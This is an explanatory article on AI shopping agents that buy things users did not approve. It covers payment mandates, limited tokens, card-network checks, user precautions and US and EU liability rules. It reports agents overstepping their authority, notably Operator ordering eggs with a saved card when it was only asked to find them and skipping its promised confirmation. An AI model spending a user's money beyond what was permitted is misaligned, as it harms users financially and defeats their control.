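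An older mandate could still allow an unwanted purchase. Suppose the user signed one last week for a single shirt under $30, valid for a month, and then forgot about it. The $24 shirt meets those conditions, so it would pass AP2's checks even though the user now only wants to look. To reduce this risk, AP2 recommends that each open mandate expire as soon as the agent can reasonably be expected to finish its task.

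Luitel proposes a stricter design in which the agent's developer would turn each request into limits that other companies can check. For the shirt, the limits might be to search for 15 minutes, buy nothing and not pass any purchasing power to another agent. The user would approve these limits, and the shop would check them before accepting an order. If the shop required the record for today's task, it would see the ban on buying and refuse the order despite last week's permission. The user would get a receipt showing the attempted checkout and the reason the shop blocked it.

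Even this design can't guarantee that the developer's software translates the user's request into the correct limits. A user who skims the limits could approve "buy one shirt under $30" by mistake. But the developer would keep the user's original words, so an investigator could later compare them with the limits.

### Limited payment tokens in ChatGPT

The Agentic Commerce Protocol, developed by OpenAI and Stripe, relies on the customer pressing a button and on a payment token with narrow limits. It launched with ChatGPT's Instant Checkout in September 2025. US users could initially buy one item at a time from Etsy sellers and merchants on Shopify, according to MacRumors' *You Can Now Buy Stuff Directly in ChatGPT*.

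In that version, ChatGPT displayed a product with a "Buy" option, and the customer chose a payment method and confirmed the order. ChatGPT then sent the shop the order and a token in place of the card number. If the shop accepted the order, it charged the token through its payment processor. The token worked only at one seller, up to a maximum amount and until a set time.

A token for the $24 shirt therefore couldn't pay a different shop or cover a $240 coat. But it wouldn't prove what the customer had asked for, so the shop would have to trust that ChatGPT had obtained a real confirmation. The button protects a customer who only wants to look, because the agent has no token to spend until the customer presses it.

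FStech's *Banks, bots and buying* reported in late 2025 that OpenAI had extended Instant Checkout through partnerships with Walmart and PayPal. OpenAI has since moved away from the feature, so it is no longer a general way to shop in ChatGPT. The protocol doesn't depend on Instant Checkout, and other services can still use limited tokens. Link's one-time cards have a similar spending limit but also work on ordinary checkout pages.

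### What Visa and Mastercard check

The card networks' programs mainly establish which agent is paying and for whom. Visa uses a process it calls "Know Your Agent" to vet companies that build agents. Its Trusted Agent Protocol then lets a shop verify that an agent is genuine by checking the signatures on the agent's web requests.

Visa replaces the card number with a token that works only for one authorized agent, with the cardholder's consent. A separate identifier marks the payment as an agent's purchase so the bank can apply different risk rules. For example, the bank could ask the customer to confirm an agent's first purchase at an unfamiliar shop.

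Mastercard's Agent Pay also authenticates agents. Mastercard argues that banks and merchants can better detect fraud and settle disputes when they can see that an agent made a purchase. In controlled trials in Europe, customers used passkeys to authorize an agent's purchases on Priceless.com, Mastercard's site for travel and events.

These checks should stop an unknown program from spending with a stolen agent token, but they are weaker against a well-known agent that misunderstands its user. An agent that wrongly ordered the $24 shirt could be registered and have a valid token, and the amount would look normal. Mastercard warns in its guidance that credentials can be valid but "misaligned with intent".

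Mastercard is also preparing for purchases that nobody could confirm one by one. Its Agent Pay for Machines lets software buy from other software. American Banker's *Is the agentic payments wave leaving banks behind?* gives the example of a small business owner whose agent buys a web domain and pays for hosting within a budget. Mastercard expects a very large number of very small payments, so users would have to rely mainly on the budget, rather than confirmation, to control what the agent buys.

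Shops could check agents more easily if the payment networks used the same method. Visa and Mastercard are working with the payments company Ant International on a shared know-your-agent protocol, according to *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce* (Adams, 2026).

### The ordinary checkout page

A browser agent can buy with a saved card without a mandate, an agent token or a place on Visa's list, because it clicks through the same pages as a human customer and the shop charges the card it has on file. AP2 can block an order only at a shop that asks for a mandate, and most shops have no reason to ask for one when an order arrives through their website.

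To close this gap, a shop would have to recognize agents on its ordinary pages and refuse their orders unless they presented a mandate. The shop would lose some sales and sometimes mistake a person for an agent. An agent running in the user's own browser is especially hard to recognize because it shares the user's login and internet connection.

Forter counted 80% of agent orders on shops' ordinary pages in late November 2026, so at most 20% could have gone through a shop's mandate check. The true share is probably much lower, because not every checkout protocol uses mandates. Many orders without that check still had some protection, because Muse, which placed more than half of all agent orders, has approval buttons.

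In the UK and EU, an older check can stop a browser agent from buying with a saved card. Freshfields (2026), a law firm, explains that the rules there require "strong customer authentication" when a customer starts an electronic payment. The customer must provide at least two of three things: something they know, such as a PIN; something they have, such as a phone; and something they are, such as a fingerprint. If the bank sends a prompt to the user's phone, an agent in the browser can't answer it.

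This check would catch some purchases an agent made by mistake, but EU rules exempt many online payments of up to €30, so an agent could still buy the $24 shirt without it. The United States has no equivalent general requirement, which helps explain how Operator could pay for Fowler's eggs without any action from him.

The same authentication check also hinders purchases that users want agents to make. Freshfields suggests giving the agent a token with a narrow scope and a time limit, as evidence that the user has already authenticated. The agent could then spend without a new prompt until the token expired, which would bring back the problem of the forgotten mandate.

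Banks have more control over their own websites. Major US banks are detecting and removing unauthorized agents that act inside customers' accounts, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Crack Down on Unauthorized AI Agents Operating Inside Customer Accounts* (2026). Removing them may prevent an unwanted transfer, but it doesn't help when the agent is logged in to a shop, because the bank sees only a card payment.

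### The banks' warning

In September 2026, NatWest, Bank of America, ING, Capital One, Commonwealth Bank of Australia and New Zealand's ASB Bank published a joint report on AI shopping agents. The banks wanted to enable agent purchases but warned that the technology was advancing faster than standards and consumer protections. They wrote that customers worry agents "may buy the wrong thing or spend too much", according to a Reuters story carried by The Express Tribune as *Int'l banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks* (2026).

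The banks warned that agents might ask customers for their card details and type them directly into websites. This would also bypass the new checks, because the shop would receive an ordinary card number. They also warned that agents might steer customers towards payment methods with weaker protections. That concern is reasonable, though banks that issue cards also have a commercial interest in having customers keep using them.

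PYMNTS's *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (2026) reports that banks want companies to disclose when an agent is involved in a transaction. The banks also want each purchase to carry an auditable record of what the customer asked for, what authority the customer granted, and what happened before and after payment. Disclosure could help a bank stop a purchase the customer did not approve, because the bank could ask the customer before approving the charge. The audit record would mostly help afterwards, in deciding who pays for the mistake.

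The Express Tribune includes no response from Google, OpenAI or the card networks. AP2 would supply part of the record the banks want, because its mandates show what the user approved and its receipts show whether the shop and payment processor accepted it. But AP2 doesn't require anyone to keep the user's original words, which matter most when an agent has mistaken "find" for "buy".

The AI AGENT Act, a US Senate bill introduced by Mark Warner in July 2026, would generally require agents that act for users to log their actions in real time. It would also direct the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to identify or develop standards for verifying that a user gave an agent authority. Luitel notes that the bill doesn't expressly require evidence that connects the records of the agent's developer, the shop and the payment service. NIST proposes to start its own project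 on agent identity with agents used inside organizations and leave consumer shopping agents for later.

### How far these checks have spread

The companies behind these systems have said more about who can use them than about how many purchases they check. Mastercard reports that all its issuers in Europe can support Agent Pay at the network level, but the live purchases it describes there were controlled trials. The Australian bank ANZ called joining Visa's Agentic Ready program "a first practical step", according to eCommerceNews Australia.

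Shops seem less prepared than the card networks. The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail* surveyed 100 senior finance and risk managers at British online retailers. The managers believed agents were already buying on their sites, and most were preparing for it, but far fewer felt they had the standards or guidance they needed.

Demand for delegated purchases is also still limited. The consultancy Bain finds that most people who shop with generative AI use it for research and comparison. The British retailer John Lewis said in September 2026 that 2.5% of searches came from AI agents, up from 0.3% a year earlier, but a search may not lead to a purchase. If most users only want to research and compare products, a check that blocks buying by default would suit them.

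### What users can do themselves

Users don't have to wait for shops to adopt mandates. They can limit what an agent is able to spend before they give it a task:

| Measure | What it prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Let the agent browse logged out | Spending from the shop account, including its saved cards and credit | The agent uses a card saved in the browser |
| Remove saved cards from the shop and browser | Card payments for which the user hasn't supplied a number | The agent uses store credit or a linked wallet |
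| Pay with a virtual card that has a limit | Charges above the limit | The agent buys something unwanted for less |
| Use a virtual card that works only once | Later charges, such as a membership renewal | The first purchase is unwanted |
| Pause the card in the bank's app | New purchases with that card during a search | The agent uses another payment method |

For a task that only involves searching, it is safest to let the agent browse logged out, in a browser with no saved cards. Comet, for example, took the card details for Guardio's fake Walmart order from the browser. Fowler couldn't have had Operator browse logged out, since it needed his logins to search the grocery services. But he could have removed his saved cards first, which would probably have forced Operator to stop at the payment form.

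Removing cards doesn't remove every way to pay. One agent reportedly used a customer's refund to order a replacement swimsuit. A restaurant that already has the customer's card on file may also take a booking without payment and charge a fee later.

A virtual card is more useful when the user does want the agent to buy something, but its spending limit has to suit the task. A $30 limit wouldn't have stopped the $24 shirt. For the $62 grocery order that included a $6 trial membership, a $65 limit would have let the membership through, while a $56 limit would have blocked the whole order. A single-use card would make the membership's first renewal payment fail, but the user might still owe the money and would need to cancel the membership.

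## Who bears the loss when an agent buys something unapproved?

After an unwanted order, the user can try to recover the money from the shop, the card issuer or the agent's developer. US law doesn't clearly entitle the user to a refund from any of them. The EU gives shoppers 14 days to change their minds about most online purchases, though not about food that spoils.

Who bears the loss depends largely on whether a purchase counts as "unauthorized" when the user gave the agent a login but didn't tell it to buy. No court appears to have decided this for a browser agent. In June 2026, PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* described the wider question of who is responsible when an agent harms consumers as "wide open". The existing rules predate these agents, so we can only estimate how a court would apply them to the purchase of Fowler's eggs.

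### The egg order on a credit card

Regulation Z, the federal rule on credit cards, limits what a cardholder owes for unauthorized use. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Special credit card provisions* (2014) defines this as use by someone other than the cardholder who lacks "actual, implied, or apparent authority", and from which the cardholder receives no benefit.

It is unclear whether anyone other than Fowler used his card. The regulation counts only people and organizations as persons, and Operator is neither. His bank could argue that Operator was his tool, like a browser that fills in forms, and that he therefore used the card himself. Fowler could reply that OpenAI, an organization, used the card through software it controlled.

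If a court accepted Fowler's reply, it would then consider whether there was authority for the purchase. Under *Comment for 1026.12*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, state law determines whether authority exists. Actual authority is what the user permitted, and implied authority covers what that permission reasonably includes. Fowler has a good argument that neither existed, because Operator could find eggs without buying any.

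Apparent authority is harder for Fowler to dispute, because it depends on what the seller could reasonably conclude from his conduct. Instacart received an order from his account, with his saved card and address, and had no reason to doubt it. The concept doesn't fit perfectly, since Instacart presumably thought it was dealing with Fowler himself, not with someone acting for him.

US courts have sometimes interpreted apparent authority broadly. In Towers World Airways v. PHH Aviation (1991), a company had let a pilot use its fuel card, but not for charter flights. He charged about $89,000 in fuel for charter flights, and a federal appeals court held the company liable.

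Under the CFPB's commentary, a cardholder also has to pay when a relative or coworker who may use the card exceeds their permission, until the cardholder notifies the issuer that the person may no longer use it. Kiplinger likens an AI agent to such a person. The comparison works for a user who asked for a laptop and got the wrong one. It works less well for Fowler, because the commentary describes a person with authority to make credit transactions, and he had given Operator no such authority.

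The biggest obstacle to his claim may be that he received the eggs. They gave him some benefit, even if he could have bought a dozen elsewhere for $5.99, and the definition doesn't specify how large the benefit must be. By contrast, the man whom Instinct reportedly left with a $200 restaurant fee got no meal, so he could more easily show that he hadn't benefited.

If the egg order counted as unauthorized, Fowler would probably owe nothing. The usual limit is $50, but under the commentary an issuer can't charge the cardholder at all when someone without authority orders over the internet using only the details printed on the card. In a lawsuit, the issuer would have to prove that the use was authorized, though few people would go to court over $31.43.

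A cardholder can also dispute a billing error, which includes a charge for goods that never arrived. That would help a customer of Guardio's fake Walmart shop whether or not the agent had authority to buy. Another provision lets cardholders bring a complaint about a shop against the card issuer, but generally only for purchases above $50, so it wouldn't cover the eggs.

Users should promptly object to unwanted charges. In DBI Architects v. American Express (2004), a federal appeals court found that a company could create apparent authority for an employee's later charges by repeatedly paying the bills without protest. A user who ignores one unwanted order might similarly find the next harder to dispute.

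### The same order on a debit card

Regulation E covers debit payments. Its definition of an unauthorized transfer, reproduced in BankersOnline's *Part 1005*, depends only on actual authority, which would help Fowler. But the consumer must also have received no benefit from the transfer. And a transfer by anyone to whom the consumer "furnished the access device" isn't unauthorized unless the consumer has already told the bank that the person may no longer make transfers.

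SHAZAM's *Reg E and Unauthorized EFT Claims* gives the example of a friend who offers to fetch an ingredient for dinner, then also buys a few things for themselves. If the cardholder gave the friend a debit card for the errand, the cardholder would normally bear the cost of the extra items under the exception.

It is less clear that Fowler furnished an access device. The CFPB defines one as a card, code or other means of access to a consumer's account that can start an electronic transfer. His Instacart login could start a payment from a saved debit card, but it gave access to an account at a shop, not a bank. OpenAI had also designed Operator so that it didn't see the passwords users typed. Fowler might argue that he furnished only a logged-in session, though a bank could answer that this is still a means of access.

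| Question | Credit card (Regulation Z) | Debit card (Regulation E) |
|---|---|---|
| Which authority defeats the user's claim? | Actual, implied or apparent | Actual |
| Does receiving the goods matter? | Yes | Yes |
| What if the user gave someone access? | The user pays if that person was allowed to buy and went too far | The user pays for that person's transfers until they notify the bank |
| What can the user owe for unauthorized payments? | At most $50, and usually nothing for an internet order | Potentially an unlimited amount after a late report |

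The last row matters most if an agent keeps buying. America's Credit Unions' *Back to Basics* notes that a credit union may always charge its member less than the maximum. With a debit card, the money also leaves the user's account before the dispute begins, but the bank must generally return it provisionally if the investigation takes more than ten business days.

### Was there a contract with the shop?

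A user who wins a dispute with the card issuer may still owe the shop. Most of the relevant contract law is in the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law that every state except New York has adopted. It defines an electronic agent as an automated means of starting an action or responding to electronic records without a person's review. Such agents can form a contract even if nobody knew about the transaction.

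The official comments on UETA treat an electronic agent as a tool, so whoever uses it is generally responsible for the results. On that view, Operator's click was Fowler's act, and he owed Instacart for the eggs. But the drafters, who finished in 1999, had in mind programs that could act only within preset limits. They anticipated that later agents might act autonomously and left courts to interpret the definition of "electronic agent" accordingly.

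UETA also lets an individual cancel the effect of a mistake made while dealing with another party's electronic agent, if that agent gave no opportunity to prevent or correct it. To do so, the individual must promptly report the mistake, follow reasonable instructions about returning what they received, and not have benefited from it.

The rule fits someone who types 11 instead of 1 on a website that places the order immediately. It doesn't fit Fowler's case well, because Operator made the mistake. Instacart's website, which was the other party's electronic agent, also had a checkout page where a buyer could review the order, though it was Operator that viewed the page.

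Ordinary contract law sometimes excuses one side's mistake, especially if the other side had reason to know about it. Quoine v. B2C2 (2020) was a dispute over cryptocurrency trades that two programs made at roughly 250 times the market price. To decide what each side knew, Singapore's highest court looked at what the programmer knew or believed when writing the program. That test works for a program that always responds to the same input in the same way, but it would be hard to apply to Operator, whose developers never decided that it should buy these eggs.

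### The EU's rules

EU law requires a shop to label its order button with words such as "order with obligation to pay". If the shop doesn't, the customer isn't bound by the order. But when an agent clicks the button, the user may never see the label. The customer is supposed to explicitly acknowledge the duty to pay, and no court appears to have decided whether an agent's click is enough. A shop that labeled its button correctly could reasonably argue that it had met its obligations.

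Strong customer authentication would have protected Fowler better if his bank had asked for it. The prompt has to be tied to the amount and the payee, so he could have refused a payment of $31.43 to Instacart. But his bill was about €30 at the February 2025 exchange rate, around the limit for the small-payment exemption, so the bank might not have asked.

If the bank skips the check and the payment was unauthorized, the bank must refund the customer unless the customer acted fraudulently. When a customer denies authorizing a payment, the bank has to prove that they did, and a record that the card was used isn't necessarily enough. The bank could still argue that the customer consented by logging the agent in to an account with a saved card.

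The 14-day right of withdrawal avoids that argument, because the customer doesn't need a reason. The period starts when the goods arrive. The shop must refund the price and the standard delivery charge, while the customer usually pays for the return. The right doesn't cover goods that spoil quickly, which would include eggs, or services such as catering on a specific date. The United States has no general equivalent for online purchases.

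Applied to the reported cases as if they had happened in the EU, the right would help with only some of them:

| Purchase | Could the user withdraw within 14 days? |
|---|---|
| Fowler's dozen eggs or Smith's 72 | Probably not, because eggs spoil |
| Replacement swimsuit | Yes, unless the shop sealed it for hygiene reasons and the customer opened it |
| Restaurant booking with a $200 fee | Probably not, because it was for a specific date |
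| Apple Watch from a fake shop | Yes on paper, but a fraudulent seller wouldn't pay |

### What companies' terms leave to the user

Companies' terms generally leave the risk with the user, as Link's do when an agent orders the wrong product. Meta's return guarantee is more generous but doesn't cover the cost of every mistake.

OpenAI's US terms of use at the time of the egg order offered its services "as is" and capped the company's liability at the greater of $100 or what the customer had paid for the service in the previous 12 months. The cap was well above the $31.43 charge, so the "as is" clause would have been the bigger obstacle to a refund. The terms sent most disputes to arbitration but let customers use small claims court.

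A user might have a better claim based on what the developer advertised. State consumer protection laws prohibit deceptive statements, and OpenAI had told users that Operator would ask before submitting an order. It later admitted Operator fell short of its safeguards. However, OpenAI could reply that it never promised the safeguards would always work.

### Refunds and disputes in practice

For most people, the shop's return policy matters more than any of these legal arguments. A shop that can resell a kettle may take it back without asking who ordered it. Groceries are harder to return, so the user's best chance of avoiding the loss is to cancel before the shop packs the order.

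Card issuers offer less certain help. KSL's *Your AI can shop for you* reports that Bank of America, Capital One, ING and other banks have warned that customers may have to pay if an AI they authorized misunderstands them. Kiplinger reports that American Express is the only credit card provider offering protection against incorrect AI purchases, but doesn't give the conditions. Neither article reports how often banks approve such claims.

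A dispute over an agent's order can also look like an attempt to avoid paying. Under Visa's rules, a shop can defeat some fraud claims by showing earlier undisputed purchases with matching details, such as the device and delivery address. An order placed by an agent in the user's own browser would probably match on all of them. Operator ran on a remote computer, so the device would not have matched, though the account and address would have.

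Describing what happened is therefore better than reporting a stolen card. Aaron Painter, whom Kiplinger interviewed, recommends disputing the charge in writing, revoking the agent's access and taking screenshots of all transactions. Telling the bank that the agent may no longer use the card also matters legally, because both federal rules make exceptions for purchases made after such a notice.

### Should the user or the developer pay?

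The case for making users pay is that they choose the agent, give it access and know best what they wanted. The shop has usually done nothing wrong. If users could cancel any order by blaming an agent, some would do so because they regretted the purchase, and shops would have to raise prices or block agents. Users can also protect themselves, for example by removing saved cards before asking an agent to search.

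The case for making developers pay relies on an idea from the economic analysis of law, that a loss should fall on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply. Fowler didn't realize that Operator could use his saved cards, and he couldn't retrain it to ask first. OpenAI could change Operator's behavior for all users, and its written confirmation policy later reduced unauthorized transactions in tests.

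The Consumer Federation of America complains in *No Matter How Cute They Look, AI Agents Are Not Your Friends* that agents get more trust and access but "even less responsibility". The piece is mainly about personalized pricing, but the complaint also applies to terms that let an agent spend money but make the user responsible for its mistakes.

Refunding unapproved purchases need not be expensive for developers if such purchases are as rare as they should be. At Forter's average of $218 per agent order, and using illustrative error rates, full refunds would cost about 22 cents averaged across all orders if one in a thousand were unapproved, or $2.18 if one in a hundred were. False claims would raise the cost, and returned goods would reduce it.

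The developer's responsibility is clearest when the user never asked to buy anything, or when the agent gave the wrong total when asking for approval. It is weakest when the user approved an accurate list that included an item they no longer want. Telling these cases apart requires a record of the request and the approval, which the developer is best placed to keep. If developers had to pay whenever they couldn't produce this record, they would have a good reason to keep it. AP2's mandates could supply part of the evidence, but not the original request.

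A third approach protects the user only when the shop should have noticed something odd. For example, an optional rule in the UN's 2024 model law on automated contracting would stop a shop from relying on an agent's action if the shop knew or should have known that the user couldn't reasonably have expected it. The rule might cover an order for a thousand cartons of eggs, but Instacart had no reason to question an order for a dozen eggs.

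The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to software released from December 9, 2026, cover injury, damaged property and lost data, but not the cost of an unwanted order.

### What the AI AGENT Act would change

The AI AGENT Act (S. 5051) is mainly about competition. It would require large online platforms to admit outside agents chosen by users on the same terms as the users themselves, and it would impose duties on those agents. The June draft, *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026), covers platforms with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in any month of the past year.

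Under the draft, an agent may not manage a user's purchases in a way that is "inconsistent with the directions or reasonable expectations of the user". An agent that bought eggs when the user had only asked it to find them would probably break that rule. The agent must also show the user its real-time log on request. The developer couldn't remove these duties through its terms of service or by getting the user's consent.

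The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would enforce the duties and could count every affected user as a separate violation when setting a fine. Users could complain to the FTC, but the draft gives them no right to sue. The FTC can seek refunds for consumers when a company breaks this type of rule, so some users might get their money back.

However, a single unwanted order might not be enough to hold a developer responsible. The draft would require developers to take reasonable measures to keep their agents within the rules, but it attributes an agent's own violations to its developer only if there is a "pattern or practice" of them. People who run an agent for themselves would count as its provider, so a user of open-source software such as OpenClaw could have nobody else to hold responsible.

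The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) finds that the draft bill doesn't settle when an agent can bind its user or how to divide losses among consumers, sellers, platforms and developers. The bill also doesn't address agents that control the user's browser and appear to the shop as the user. Both gaps affect Fowler's case. The bill would create a working group on harm from agents' mistakes, but only harm to businesses and the government.

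Warner is the only sponsor listed in the U.S. Senate's record of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026). He introduced the bill on July 21, and the Senate referred it to its commerce committee, where it was still pending when Davis Wright Tremaine analyzed it. It will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless it passes first.

Other bills from the fall of 2026 would make AI companies liable for different harms. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy concerns hacking by agents, as Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu (2026) in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.

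### NIST's work on agent identity

NIST is working on how to identify agents and prove what they are allowed to do. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (February 2026), it proposed a demonstration project and asked for advice on identification, authorization, audit records and non-repudiation, meaning evidence that stops someone from plausibly denying an action later. Such evidence could make disputes over unwanted orders easier to settle by showing which agent acted and under whose permission.

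NIST's work wouldn't require shops or developers to do anything, because NIST offers organizations practical guidance and doesn't regulate them. The work also doesn't cover refunds or liability. Even a perfect record of an agent's identity and login wouldn't show whether the user asked the agent to find a product or to buy it, unless the record also included the user's request. The AI AGENT Act would expand this work by giving NIST 180 days to identify or develop standards for permissions that are limited in scope and easy to revoke, including for online shopping.

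*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the description of a November 10 conference talk, says that NIST received more than 600 formal responses to its paper and refers to a "planned" demonstration project. In mid-November, NIST's *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* page still called the project "potential" and invited comments on its scope.
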